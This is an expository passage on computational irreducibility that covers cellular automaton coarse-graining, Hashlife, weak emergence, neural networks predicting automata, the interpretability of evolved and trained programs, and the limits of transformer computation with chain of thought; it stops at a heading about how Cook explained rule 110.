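A summary can be exact but contain almost no information. The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 shows only that 01010 never appears after the starting row. Even the reduction of rule 146 soon stops being informative. From a random starting row, a given block is completely black after thirty steps only if 63 particular cells all started black, which happens about once in nine quintillion cases. The coarse picture is blank by then, while the individual cells of rule 146 are still producing an irregular pattern.

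*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) raises two further objections. The first is that nobody can know whether a coarse prediction will work for all starting rows and any number of steps without running them all. This is incorrect for the coarse-grainings described here, because the finite test of all 2^(3N) arrangements covers every row and every later step. It does apply to summaries that people have only observed to work, such as the even split in rule 30's centre column. The second objection is that large-scale prediction seems to reveal little about rule 30, which agrees with what Israeli and Goldenfeld found.

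They accepted that the rule 110 example might look trivial and offered better ones. One was rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. They grouped the cells in pairs and gave each pair one of three colours, depending on whether it held no cars, one or two. The resulting automaton shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams, with some distortion at the edges of the jams. A driver would want to know about these but would not need the positions of individual cars.

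Another example starts from a universal automaton with fourteen colours, devised by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Part of its rule table doesn't affect its universal computation, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in that part so that a cell keeps its colour. They could then reduce the automaton to one with four colours in which nothing ever changes. The four-colour version shows where three kinds of lasting structure are, which is more informative than a blank row, though this result depended on how they filled in the table.

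*Prediction* (2010) defends the approach more broadly, arguing that physics works because physicists ask only for approximate answers. This defence is sound for physics, where researchers usually start with a quantity that interests them and look for a law it obeys. Israeli and Goldenfeld's search instead tries every projection and keeps whatever passes the test, so someone still has to check whether the result is useful.

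### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram calls a predictable feature of an irreducible process a pocket of reducibility. He claims in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that every irreducible system has infinitely many of these pockets, and that science is possible because scientists concentrate on them. He expects trained neural networks to have limited pockets too (*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, 2024).

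The formulas for Rule 30's right-hand diagonals amount to infinitely many pockets of reducibility, yet they provide no known shortcut for computing the centre column. Infinitely many predictable features may therefore not include the one somebody wants. Wolfram acknowledges this, writing that it is "not clear at the outset" how significant the pockets will be for things people care about.

Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life can be predicted without simulating every step. In Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. If a glider has the grid to itself, it will therefore have moved a million cells diagonally after four million steps. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*,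 argue that an observer with limited computing power would learn the kinds of object in Life and how they behave, while an observer with unlimited power could simulate every cell. On their account, the limited observer can therefore learn structure that nobody wrote into the rule. But its predictions depend on how well it knows the objects, and when several gliders collide, it needs to know the result of that particular collision.

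### Hashlife

Bill Gosper's *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984) describes his algorithm, now called Hashlife, which exploits such regularities without anyone having to recognise a glider. Like coarse-graining, it works with blocks, but it loses no information and gives exact later states.

Hashlife divides the grid into squares whose sides are powers of two. From the cells in a 4 × 4 square, the program can work out the central 2 × 2 square one step later, because cells outside the 4 × 4 square cannot affect the centre in one step. It stores this answer and looks it up whenever the same 4 × 4 pattern appears again, anywhere in the grid.

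For an 8 × 8 square it can jump two steps:

1. It takes nine overlapping 4 × 4 squares and finds the centre of each one step later. Together the nine centres form a 6 × 6 square.
2. It takes four overlapping 4 × 4 squares within that 6 × 6 square and finds their centres another step later. These form the central 4 × 4 square of the original, two steps on.
3. It stores the result, so the next identical 8 × 8 square needs only one look-up.

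The same procedure builds 16 × 16 squares from 8 × 8 squares, and so on. Doubling the side also doubles the jump, so a square 2⁴² cells wide can jump 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion. For a pattern such as a glider gun, which sends out an identical glider every thirty steps, nearly all the squares have appeared before, so the program rarely computes anything new.

If the squares don't repeat, Hashlife's stored answers are useless. The program still has to compute and store an answer for each new square, so it can be slower than ordinary simulation and run out of memory. A one-dimensional version would have this problem with rule 30. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible blocks of 64 cells, but a million rows of the pattern contain only about a trillion positions for such a block. If the irregular part of the pattern is as random as it looks, most of the 64-cell blocks in it would appear only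 once.

### Weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau considered systems made of many small parts that follow a rule. He called a large-scale property of such a system weakly emergent if someone can derive it from that rule and the system's external conditions, including its starting state, but only by simulating the system.

The R-pentomino, a group of five live cells in Life, shows what he had in mind. It grows into a large, irregular pattern and stabilises only after 1,103 steps. The rule and the five starting cells determine this number, but people learned it by running the pattern. By contrast, a 2 × 2 square of live cells on an empty grid never changes, and a person can prove this by applying the rule once. Each live cell has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell has more than two.

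Bedau called this emergence weak to distinguish it from a stronger kind, in which a whole has powers that its parts and their interactions don't determine. In weak emergence, every fact about the whole follows from facts about the parts. He also thought researchers could discover general laws about weakly emergent behaviour by observing many simulations, much as in an experimental science.

Bedau's definition has the same weakness as Wolfram's. Showing that a property is weakly emergent requires proving that it can't be derived without simulation, and nobody has done this for interesting cases. But Bedau's definition is more precise in one respect, because it applies to individual properties rather than a whole system. In rule 146, for example, the fate of a completely black block is not weakly emergent, because rule 128 predicts it, but the exact arrangement of the other cells may well be.

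### Neural networks as predictors

People devised the shortcuts that use projections and stored squares, but a neural network might find one that no person has thought of. It would be easy to recognise from the amount of work involved. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of work for a grid of a given size, so if it kept giving exact answers as the number of steps to predict increased, it would have found a shortcut.

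*It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon, 2020) shows that a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every place on a grid, can compute n steps of Life with 2n + 1 layers. Such a network simulates Life step by step, since each further step needs two more layers. Although networks of this size can do the computation, they rarely learned it from random starting weights, and learning it reliably took many more weights than the computation required.

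In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained a convolutional network with 59 layers and about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of one automaton, 64 cells wide. Its task was to predict the bottom half of each picture from the top half. In tests over 64 steps, its predictions were mostly right where the behaviour was simple and only vaguely right elsewhere, and a small error at one step spoiled the steps after it. He published pictures of the predictions but no accuracy figures. When similar networks failed to predict the paths of three bodies under gravity, he took this as further evidence of irreducibility.

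*Beyond Memorization* (2025) measured how accuracy falls with each extra step. Its automata had 20 cells, and each new cell depended on five earlier ones, so there were about 4.3 billion possible rules. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, was given ten successive rows and had to work out the rule and predict a later row. The test rules had not appeared in training.

| Steps ahead | Later row given directly | Each step written out first |
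|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 90% |
| 2 | 40% | over 90% |
| 3 | under 25% | over 90% |
| 4 | under 25% | over 90% |

The figures in the middle column are for a four-layer transformer. Adding layers improved three-step predictions up to about twelve layers, but even sixteen layers did not make four-step predictions reliable. Making the layers wider hardly helped. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) had earlier reported the same difficulty in skipping two or three steps, though its transformer could still skip one. The task quickly becomes harder because a cell four steps ahead depends on 17 starting cells, so a direct look-up table would need 131,072 entries, compared with 32 for the rule itself. The transformers succeeded when they were trained to write out each intermediate row, which is ordinary simulation.

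The paper also tested language models from 2025 on a smaller version, described in words as a game in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to what their neighbours just did. With seven friends and the 256 elementary rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72 per cent of rounds exactly right when predicting one step ahead and 69 per cent when predicting four steps ahead. With twenty friends and the larger set of rules, no model reached 10 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but a model that writes out its reasoning can simulate the game one round at a time, so a high score alone would not be evidence of a shortcut.

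Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, set a stricter test with 262,144 rules similar to Life, on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges join up. A network saw eight frames and had to predict the next eight, and a prediction counted only if all 512 cells were right. These results are for rules that the networks had not seen in training:

| Network | How it produced the frames | All 512 cells right |
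|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | one after another | 18.9% |
| Two-layer transformer | one after another | 25.8% |
| The same transformer, with each cell's earlier neighbourhood added to its input | one after another | 99.9% |
| Redesigned diffusion network | all eight together | 4.5% |
| The same design, trained to work in order | one after another | 99.4% |

A diffusion network starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. It can work on all eight frames at once, so in principle it could avoid computing them in order. But it performed badly until Guo and Liu made it finish each frame before starting the next. All their most accurate networks predict one frame at a time, so they learned to run the rule and did not learn a shortcut.

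The convolutional network in the table got 96.3 per cent of cells right, so a per-cell score can make a poor predictor look almost perfect. Guo and Liu calculate that even 99.9 per cent accuracy per cell would leave errors in about two in five predictions if the errors were independent. Their results also weaken Wolfram's inference that an automaton is irreducible if networks fail to predict it. Eight steps on this grid take only 512 cell updates, which any computer can do almost instantly, yet standard networks still failed. Such a failure may be due to the network's design or training.

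Other recent experiments are about learning a rule rather than skipping steps. In *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), two-layer transformers infer unfamiliar rules from the first rows of a pattern. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), researchers hid some entries of rule 30 and four other rules during training, so the network had to infer the missing entries from their effects on later rows. The network in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) learned single steps of rule 110 from correct examples. A network that has learned one step can produce later rows by repeating it, but this takes as many steps as running the rule itself.

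*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025) tested direct prediction of a later state using Langton's ant, an imaginary insect that turns left or right depending on the colour of its square, changes that colour and moves forward one square. Given a starting grid, a video model and a language model had to produce the whole grid several steps later. The video model needed fewer training examples, and its advantage grew with the number of steps. But this comparison measures how much training each model needs, so it doesn't show that either found a shortcut. Showing that would require keeping the network the same size, increasing the number of steps far beyond the number of its layers, and still getting exact answers for an automaton with no known shortcut.

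## Programs found by search and how they are organised inside

The networks that learned to run a cellular automaton had a short procedure to learn, namely the automaton's rule. Most tasks come with no such procedure. A search by mutation or training scores programs on their output and keeps those that score well, however they produce it. Finding out whether such a program has a recognisable mechanism requires looking inside it.

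### Automata that live for exactly 40 steps

In August 2024 Wolfram did this with programs small enough to draw in full. The first were cellular automata with three colours. Their rule tables have 3³ = 27 entries, one for each arrangement of three neighbouring cells, so there are 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, possible rules. He wanted a rule whose pattern, started from one coloured cell, would die out after exactly 40 steps.

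The search began with a rule that makes every cell white. At each step a program changed one table entry at random and ran the new rule. It discarded the change if the pattern's lifetime moved further from 40, and kept it otherwise.

Repeated runs reached the goal with different rules, which produced patterns that had little in common. An engineer might have used two signals that travel towards each other and cancel out at step 40. Wolfram saw no such clear procedure in any of the patterns, only complicated behaviour that happened to stop at the right time.

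Some entries in an evolved rule table may have no effect on the pattern it produces. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work* describes a rule from an earlier experiment whose pattern used only 18 of the 26 entries that could have mattered. The other eight could each hold any of the three colours without changing the pattern, so 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules produce the same pattern. An explanation of the pattern can leave out those eight entries.

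### Rule arrays

Wolfram then gave the search more freedom by using rule arrays, in which each cell can use a different rule at each step. He compares these choices of rule to the weights of a neural network. In his first arrays, each choice was between rule 4, which makes a cell black only for the neighbourhood 010, and rule 146, which does so only for 111, 100 and 001.

The search switched the rule at one place at a time and kept any switch that didn't make the result worse, until the pattern from one black cell lasted exactly 50 steps.

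This task has an easy solution, which uses rule 4 everywhere except in one place. Under rule 4, an isolated black cell stays black because 010 gives 1, and the white cells beside it stay white. An array made entirely of rule 4 would therefore keep one black cell for ever. If the centre cell uses rule 146 at step 51 instead, 010 gives 0 and the whole row is white. Wolfram points out that a person can build a simple solution by placing a single instance of rule 146, but that repeated mutation normally doesn't find it.

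A calculation suggests why the search rarely finds simple solutions. To produce a single black column that ends on time, the array needs the right rule at the centre cell and its two neighbours in each of 51 steps. Everywhere else the neighbourhood is 000, which gives white under both rules. A random array has the right rule at all 153 of these places about once in 10⁴⁶ tries. The search scores patterns only by their lifetime, so making the column tidier doesn't improve its score. Complicated patterns that last 50 steps are presumably far more numerous, so mutation is more likely to reach one of those. A few of Wolfram's runs ended in simple solutions after a handful of mutations, and he found no sharp distinction between these runs and the rest.

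He repeated the experiment with arrays of two-input AND and XOR. In one run with a target of 30 steps, the program tried 1,705 mutations, of which 780 contributed to the final array. The result again looked unplanned. But when he started from a uniform array and had the program test every possible single change and make the best one, it followed what he called a very "mechanical" path to a solution. The goal and the components were the same, so the starting array and the search method must affect how orderly the search is.

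A harder task was to learn a function f(x) whose value jumps between 0 and 1. The position of a single black cell in the first row represented x, and the position of a black cell in the last row represented f(x). After 50,000 random mutations the array came close to the target function, and repeated runs nearly always succeeded. Choosing the best single change at each step worked badly, because the search quickly reached an array that no single change could improve.

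Wolfram also ran a trained array on every possible starting row, including rows with several black cells, which were not used in training. The most common result was an all-white row. The two correct values, 0 and 1, were the next most common, so the array had some tendency to give sensible answers to unfamiliar inputs. He found no simple description of which rows led to which answer.

His evidence that these programs lack a mechanism consists largely of pictures in which he could see none. He also mapped which single changes would affect the result, much as an ablation does, and found large regions where changes made no difference. He did not test whether the elements that mattered formed groups with distinct roles. This kind of inspection would not reveal a mechanism that takes some work to find.

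### Engineered and minimal arrays for rule 30

Wolfram could compare readable and unreadable arrays directly when the target was a small logical function. AND and XOR both give 0 when their inputs are 0, so arrays built from them can compute only functions that give 0 for 000. These are the even-numbered elementary rules, including rule 30.

To engineer an array for rule 30, he first rewrote the rule using only AND and XOR. The formula left XOR (centre OR right) becomes:

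left XOR centre XOR right XOR (centre AND right)

This works because "centre OR right" gives the same result as XORing the two cells and then XORing in their AND. He drew the formula as a diagram of operations and laid the diagram out as an array. Every element then has a known function, either performing an operation in the formula or carrying a value to the next operation. Carrying values takes up space in the array because a cell can receive them only from its neighbours.

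He also used a logical solver to find the smallest arrays that compute rule 30, and two arrays tied for the minimum.

| How the array was found | Size | What Wolfram could see in it |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the formula | largest | each operation, with the diagram as a guide |
| Random mutation | smaller | no obvious structure |
| Solver looking for the minimum | smallest | no obvious structure |

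The engineered array would have been even larger if Wolfram had included the parts needed to copy its inputs. He says the same pattern is typical of many other systems, such as sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order.

The comparison shows that a readable solution can be larger than an unreadable one. It is weaker evidence about training, because the smallest arrays came from a solver instructed to minimise size, and many searches do not favour small solutions. The reader of the engineered array also had the help of a diagram, which the other arrays lacked. An array with three inputs has only eight cases, so a person could follow all of them by hand even if the layout were untidy.

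### How Wolfram's later essays change the picture

Wolfram's later experiments gave tidier results. In *What's Special about Life*, he evolved four-colour automata to produce three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. In one search, which took about 4,000 mutations, the early patterns were complicated but gradually became simpler, until the final rule produced an almost completely simple one. In other runs, too, the rules that came closest to the goal tended to have the most visible mechanism. Wolfram calls behaviour with at least small patches of identifiable mechanism "mechanoidal".

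Another goal was to have the four colours occur equally often at step 50, in any arrangement. One successful rule kept the colours balanced at every step, while others were balanced at step 50 but unbalanced just before and after it. Changing one cell usually spoiled the result.

He then made the search test for such damage. At each mutation, it also ran slightly disturbed versions of the pattern and rejected the mutation if any version scored worse than before. Exact solutions that survived this test commonly looked simple. Simple solutions were less common when he relaxed the requirement for an exact solution.

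These results narrow the conclusion of the 2024 essay. Search can produce a recognisable mechanism in a cellular automaton, and it seems to do so more often when the goal has a short description and the solution has to withstand disturbance. Wolfram still expects irreducible behaviour in the same systems. In some automata he evolved to produce a given sequence in the centre column, the column followed an orderly mechanism while complicated patterns continued farther away.

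Wolfram (2026), in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, extends the approach to biological form under the name "ruliobiology", the study of simple rules subject to adaptive evolution. He argues that the variety of living forms depends on computational irreducibility as well as natural selection, which Charles Darwin seemed to think was enough by itself. In his account, irreducibility supplies complicated behaviour and selection acts on it. The October essay covers the anatomy of evolved patterns, how their parts relate to the whole, and cases where separate lines of evolution converge. Wolfram presents ruliobiology as an abstract framework, not a model of any particular organism, so its patterns are primarily evidence about simple programs and bear on biology only by analogy.

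### Thompson's tone-discriminating chip

Decades before these essays, Adrian Thompson ran a search on a real electronic chip that produced a circuit no engineer would have designed. He presented the experiment at a conference in 1996 and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which is made of small logic cells that a computer can reconnect by loading a string of bits. In the experiment, a string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of a 10 × 10 block of cells.

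The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. The waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so a circuit with a clock could easily tell them apart by timing them. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than the response time of its parts.

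The search started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the output. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the computer made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be parents. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After about 3,500 generations the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The run took two to three weeks.

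Thompson then searched for the cells the circuit needed, using a program that fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and undid the change whenever performance suffered. Only 32 cells proved necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

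The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the ten-degree range that had occurred during the search, but warming the chip with a light bulb or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows shifted the frequencies it separated. When Thompson loaded the best string onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another string from the final population was almost perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

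He and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much fuller analysis in 1999. They divided the working circuit into three parts, A, B and C, and found that the whole circuit becomes inactive during the high half of each wave. A and B settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second. But the output is correct within 200 billionths of a second after the high half ends, so something in the chip must have stored information about how long the high half lasted.

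They worked out that when the high half ends, part A begins to oscillate, and the first moments of the oscillation depend on how long the high half lasted. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output. The exact delays on the connections from A matter a great deal, and the puzzling unconnected cells alter these delays from their positions on or beside the signals' routes.

The researchers could not find out how the chip stores the length of the high half. Neither a simulation nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour, and a detector for very short pulses found none circulating. Their best guess was that some stray part of the chip slowly gains or loses charge.

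The analysis recovered much of the mechanism, including three parts and the role of each, from a circuit that nobody had designed to have parts. It also showed that the circuit is very unlikely to drift into new behaviour after running for a long time, because every high half resets it to the same logical state. A physical property of the silicon remained unexplained. The chip is good evidence that a search will use any effect that improves the score, including effects missing from the engineer's diagram, but it gives little support to the idea that evolved programs work by irreducible computation.

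### Changing goals and separate parts

Thompson had done nothing to favour circuits with separate parts. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), found a way to favour them without rewarding them directly. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which give 0 only when both inputs are 1. The circuits had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and one of two goals:

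- (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)
- (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

With a single fixed goal, the search usually produced working circuits without clearly separate parts. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the two goals every 20 generations, the circuits developed one block for each XOR and a third block that combined the results.

An XOR takes four NAND gates, so two separate XOR blocks take eight. Combining their outputs takes two more gates for an AND or three for an OR. When the goal switches, a circuit with separate blocks can keep the eight XOR gates and change only the last few. If the XORs share gates with the final step, a change that suits the new goal is likely to break something else. Circuits with separate blocks therefore adapt sooner after each switch, so their descendants spread.

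Changing the goals did not produce modular circuits when the goals varied at random and shared no subproblems. Where blocks did emerge, they were easy to recognise because they matched subproblems that the experimenters had built into the goals.

### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each network takes a point's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. Running the network on every point draws the picture. Plotting the output of a unit inside the network at every point shows what that unit computes, so a reader can see how the skull is built up layer by layer.

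The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The software then mutated the networks that generated the chosen pictures, changing weights and sometimes adding units. Visitors had no set target and chose whichever pictures interested them.

Kumar and colleagues made the second network by rearranging the first into regular layers, replacing its weights with random ones and training it by gradient descent to copy the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

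| | Bred on Picbreeder | Trained to copy the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right symmetry | appears early and persists | appears only at the output |
| Inner units | separate ones for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth | an irregular patchwork |
| Effect of changing one weight | often a meaningful change, such as a wink or a taller mouth | a meaningless distortion |

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The paper compares it to badly written software in which programmers have copied the same logic into many files.

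Kumar and colleagues anticipate two doubts about the comparison. The first is that they chose which weight changes to illustrate, but they published the complete set and say the examples are representative. The second is that the trained network might be orderly when described in terms of combinations of units instead of single units. They tried one such redescription, and they also changed many weights together in random directions. The bred skull still varied in meaningful ways and the trained one did not. They report similar results for two other Picbreeder pictures.

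The cause of the difference is harder to establish. The bred network grew from a smaller one, had no fixed target and was selected by people at every generation. Visitors are more likely to keep breeding from a picture if its offspring are interesting variations, which favours networks in which small changes alter an eye or a mouth and leave the rest alone. Human taste may therefore have helped to shape parts that humans find meaningful. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to have effects similar to those they found with gradient training, and think that gradient training used in a more open-ended way might avoid them.

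Kumar and colleagues also suspect that large language models have the same fault. Their evidence is that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this to show that the model used different procedures for the two sums. Six answers cannot establish that, because a model with one procedure for addition could fail in the same way if it misread the numbers in the second question. They accept that such mistakes become rarer in larger models, but note that a network can be right about every input and still be fractured inside, as with the skull.

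### What decides between the two outcomes

If a search scores only the output on one fixed task, a tidy program has no advantage over an untidy one that scores the same. Untidy programs probably far outnumber tidy ones, so the search usually ends with an untidy one. The other experiments produced organised programs because their conditions made a program's organisation affect how likely the search was to find or keep it.

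These three searches favoured well-organised programs, although none of them measured organisation. When Kashtan and Alon switched goals, circuits with separate blocks recovered faster after each switch. Wolfram's disturbances to the patterns eliminated rules that relied on a coincidence at step 50. On Picbreeder, people could keep building on a network if its features varied independently.

A program's internal organisation also depends on where the search starts and what components it can use. A search that begins with a uniform array or a very small network may never accumulate the clutter that a random start contains. Minimising size can remove readable structure, as it did for rule 30, but penalising connections can make structure easier to read, which is why some researchers train sparse networks. The search on Thompson's chip used physical interactions that a simulation of ideal logic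 gates would have excluded. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, hoping that only circuits that didn't depend on one chip's peculiarities would survive.

### Whether Wolfram's tasks are representative

Each of Wolfram's lifetime tasks has one starting row and one target number. No subproblem comes up twice, so a program gains nothing from a reusable solution, and it never has to handle an unfamiliar input. An accidental solution is therefore as good as a principled one. His rule 30 arrays have only eight possible inputs, and the search can check them all.

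Language models learn from far more text than they could memorise case by case, and the same problems of grammar, arithmetic and fact recur in it in different combinations. In this respect their training is more like Kashtan and Alon's switching goals than a search for a pattern that lasts 40 steps. Cellular automata can also be more orderly when the task covers many inputs. For example, other researchers evolved automata to indicate whether most of their starting cells were black, and people have identified moving signals that some of these automata use.

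However, recurring structure does not guarantee an orderly network. The skull was nearly symmetrical, but the trained network did not compute one half and reuse it for the other, as it could have. The network had seen every point of the picture during training, so it never had to handle a new one, a limitation this experiment shares with Wolfram's.

Wolfram concludes from his small models that we should not expect human-level explanations of trained networks in general. His experiments do show that search can succeed without producing a recognisable mechanism. But they probably make this outcome look more common than it will be on large, varied tasks, because they leave out reuse and unfamiliar inputs, two of the conditions most likely to favour such a mechanism.

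## Whether irreducibility rules out explanation

Wolfram's small models contain programs that work without any mechanism he could see. To get from them to the claim that nobody should expect a general account of trained networks, Wolfram relies on computational irreducibility. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs as follows:

1. Training selects programs for their results, not for whether people can understand them.
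2. Programs selected in this way typically use computationally irreducible processes.
3. An irreducible process has no account simpler than the process itself.
4. A general explanation of a trained network would have to be a simpler account of that kind.
5. So nobody should expect such an explanation.

Wolfram accepts that people can trace every step a network takes, but he thinks they will lack a "global human-level explanation" of why those steps give the right answers. He allows one exception, the pockets of reducibility. For example, large networks show smooth curves during training, and there may be laws for these curves. But he doubts that such laws would reveal how a network processes information.

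### Selecting for results

Engineers who build a system step by step have to understand each step, but training does not require this understanding. Wolfram compares a trained network to a wall that someone builds from whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones happened to be there.

The comparison supports the first premise but also shows that little follows from it. A mason who can't say why a wall contains one stone rather than another can still explain why the wall stands up by pointing out which stones carry the weight. Selecting programs by their results can also indirectly favour organised ones, as Kashtan and Alon found when they alternated between two goals while evolving their circuits.

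Researchers could also reward intelligibility during training. Wolfram replies that this would cut a network off from irreducible computation, and so would probably put the successes of machine learning out of reach. He concedes that reducible ways of doing the same tasks might exist. His engineered array for rule 30 was readable, and its only drawback was that it needed some extra elements. On a large task the extra size might be prohibitive, which would be a better reason for his pessimism, but one unrelated to irreducibility.

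### Irreducibility and networks of fixed depth

Wolfram describes the processes in his evolved programs as ones "we can expect to be" irreducible. He bases this on their complicated appearance and has not proved it for any of them.

A further difficulty is that irreducibility is defined by how work grows with the number of steps. An automaton whose pattern dies after 40 steps from one coloured cell needs at most 1,680 cell updates, so there is no growth to measure. Wolfram could use a finite definition instead and call a program irreducible if no much smaller program does the same job. But his evolved arrays for rule 30 would not count as irreducible under that definition, because the solver found smaller ones, and the smaller arrays were no easier to read.

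Language models raise the same difficulty in another form. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer text increases the work within each layer but not the number of sequential steps. Complexity theorists describe the power of such networks using circuits of logic gates. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines the class TC⁰ using one circuit for each input size, built from AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates that can each take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input size, but the number of layers must stay below a fixed bound.

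Circuits of this kind can approximate any transformer of bounded depth very closely. *Let Me Think!* infers that a transformer probably can't decide in a single pass whether two points in a network are connected, because following a long chain of links takes many successive steps.

Rules 90 and 110 show the difference between tasks that fit into a fixed number of layers and tasks that probably don't. Under rule 90, Lucas's theorem gives the starting cells that affect a given later cell, and the later cell is black if an odd number of those starting cells are black. A few layers of gates can work this out for any number of steps. One layer checks whether at least one of those starting cells is black, whether at least two are, and so on, and the next layers check whether the highest count reached is odd. The first small network for rule 90 described earlier does this for two cells.

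Predicting rule 110 is P-complete, and every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC. So unless P and NC are the same class, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot predict rule 110 for arbitrarily many steps in a single pass.

A single pass takes only a small number of successive steps, so it has no room for an irreducible process that runs for longer and longer. It can still be hard to understand. A table with a billion unrelated entries needs only one look-up, but it has no short explanation. If a single pass is hard to explain, the likely reason is that it has so many parts.

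### What changes when a model writes out its steps

A language model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The number of successive stages of computation therefore grows with the length of the text. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how a transformer can use this text to imitate a Turing machine. The tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and the transformer carries out the machine's steps one at a time. Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the text.

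If transformers can write only a limited number of tokens before answering, what they can compute depends on that limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) gives the results for logarithmic and linear numbers of tokens, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports the polynomial case. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
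|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| about n | every pattern that a machine with a fixed memory can recognise, and some others |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

A transformer with only two layers can carry out any circuit of polynomial size if it can write polynomially many tokens, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). The claim that this is more than a single pass can do depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the complexity class NC¹.

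These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* notes that training might not find that setting. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) provides some experimental support. Its shallow transformers were much better at modular addition, where totals wrap round as on a clock, when they wrote out the partial sums, especially for long inputs.

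A model that writes out its steps could run rule 110 row by row, and its computation would then be as irreducible as rule 110. So the second premise may be true of a language model together with the text it generates. But part of the long process then takes place in the text, where people can read the intermediate results. The computation between one token and the next is still a pass of fixed depth.

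### A sorting program that nobody can skip

The third premise is true if a "simpler account" means one that gives later states with much less work, since irreducibility rules that out by definition. But it is false if the phrase means an account that people can state briefly and follow, because eight binary digits describe rule 30 completely, however long the pattern takes to compute.

Merge sort illustrates the difference between the two meanings. It divides a list into halves, sorts each half by the same method and then merges them. To merge the sorted halves (2, 5) and (3, 8), it repeatedly takes the smaller of the two front numbers, giving (2, 3, 5, 8).

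Merging two sorted halves works because the numbers taken so far are always in order, and no remaining number is smaller than any of them. This is true at the start, when nothing has been taken. Taking the smaller front number keeps it true, because everything behind that number in its own half and everything in the other half is at least as large. When both halves are empty, all the numbers are therefore in order. Programmers call such a fact an invariant, and this one explains why merging works for halves of any length.

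An explanation of why merge sort works doesn't let anyone skip the sorting. Ten different numbers can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and a comparison of two numbers has only two outcomes, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 orders. Any program that sorts by comparing numbers therefore needs at least 22 comparisons for some orders. Merge sort never needs more than 25. Students can learn in an afternoon why merge sort works, even though no comparison method can sort longer lists with substantially less work either. That limit is a theorem, whereas the irreducibility of rule 30 is a conjecture.

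Wolfram's best reply is that merge sort has an invariant because a person designed it around one. A program that a search picks for its results might have no invariant, or only one too complicated to be useful. That may well be true, but it would be a result of how the program came about, and irreducibility doesn't imply it. Merge sort has a clear explanation even though almost none of its work is avoidable, and the evolved arrays for rule 30 had no visible explanation even though they did avoidable work.

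### How Cook explained rule 110

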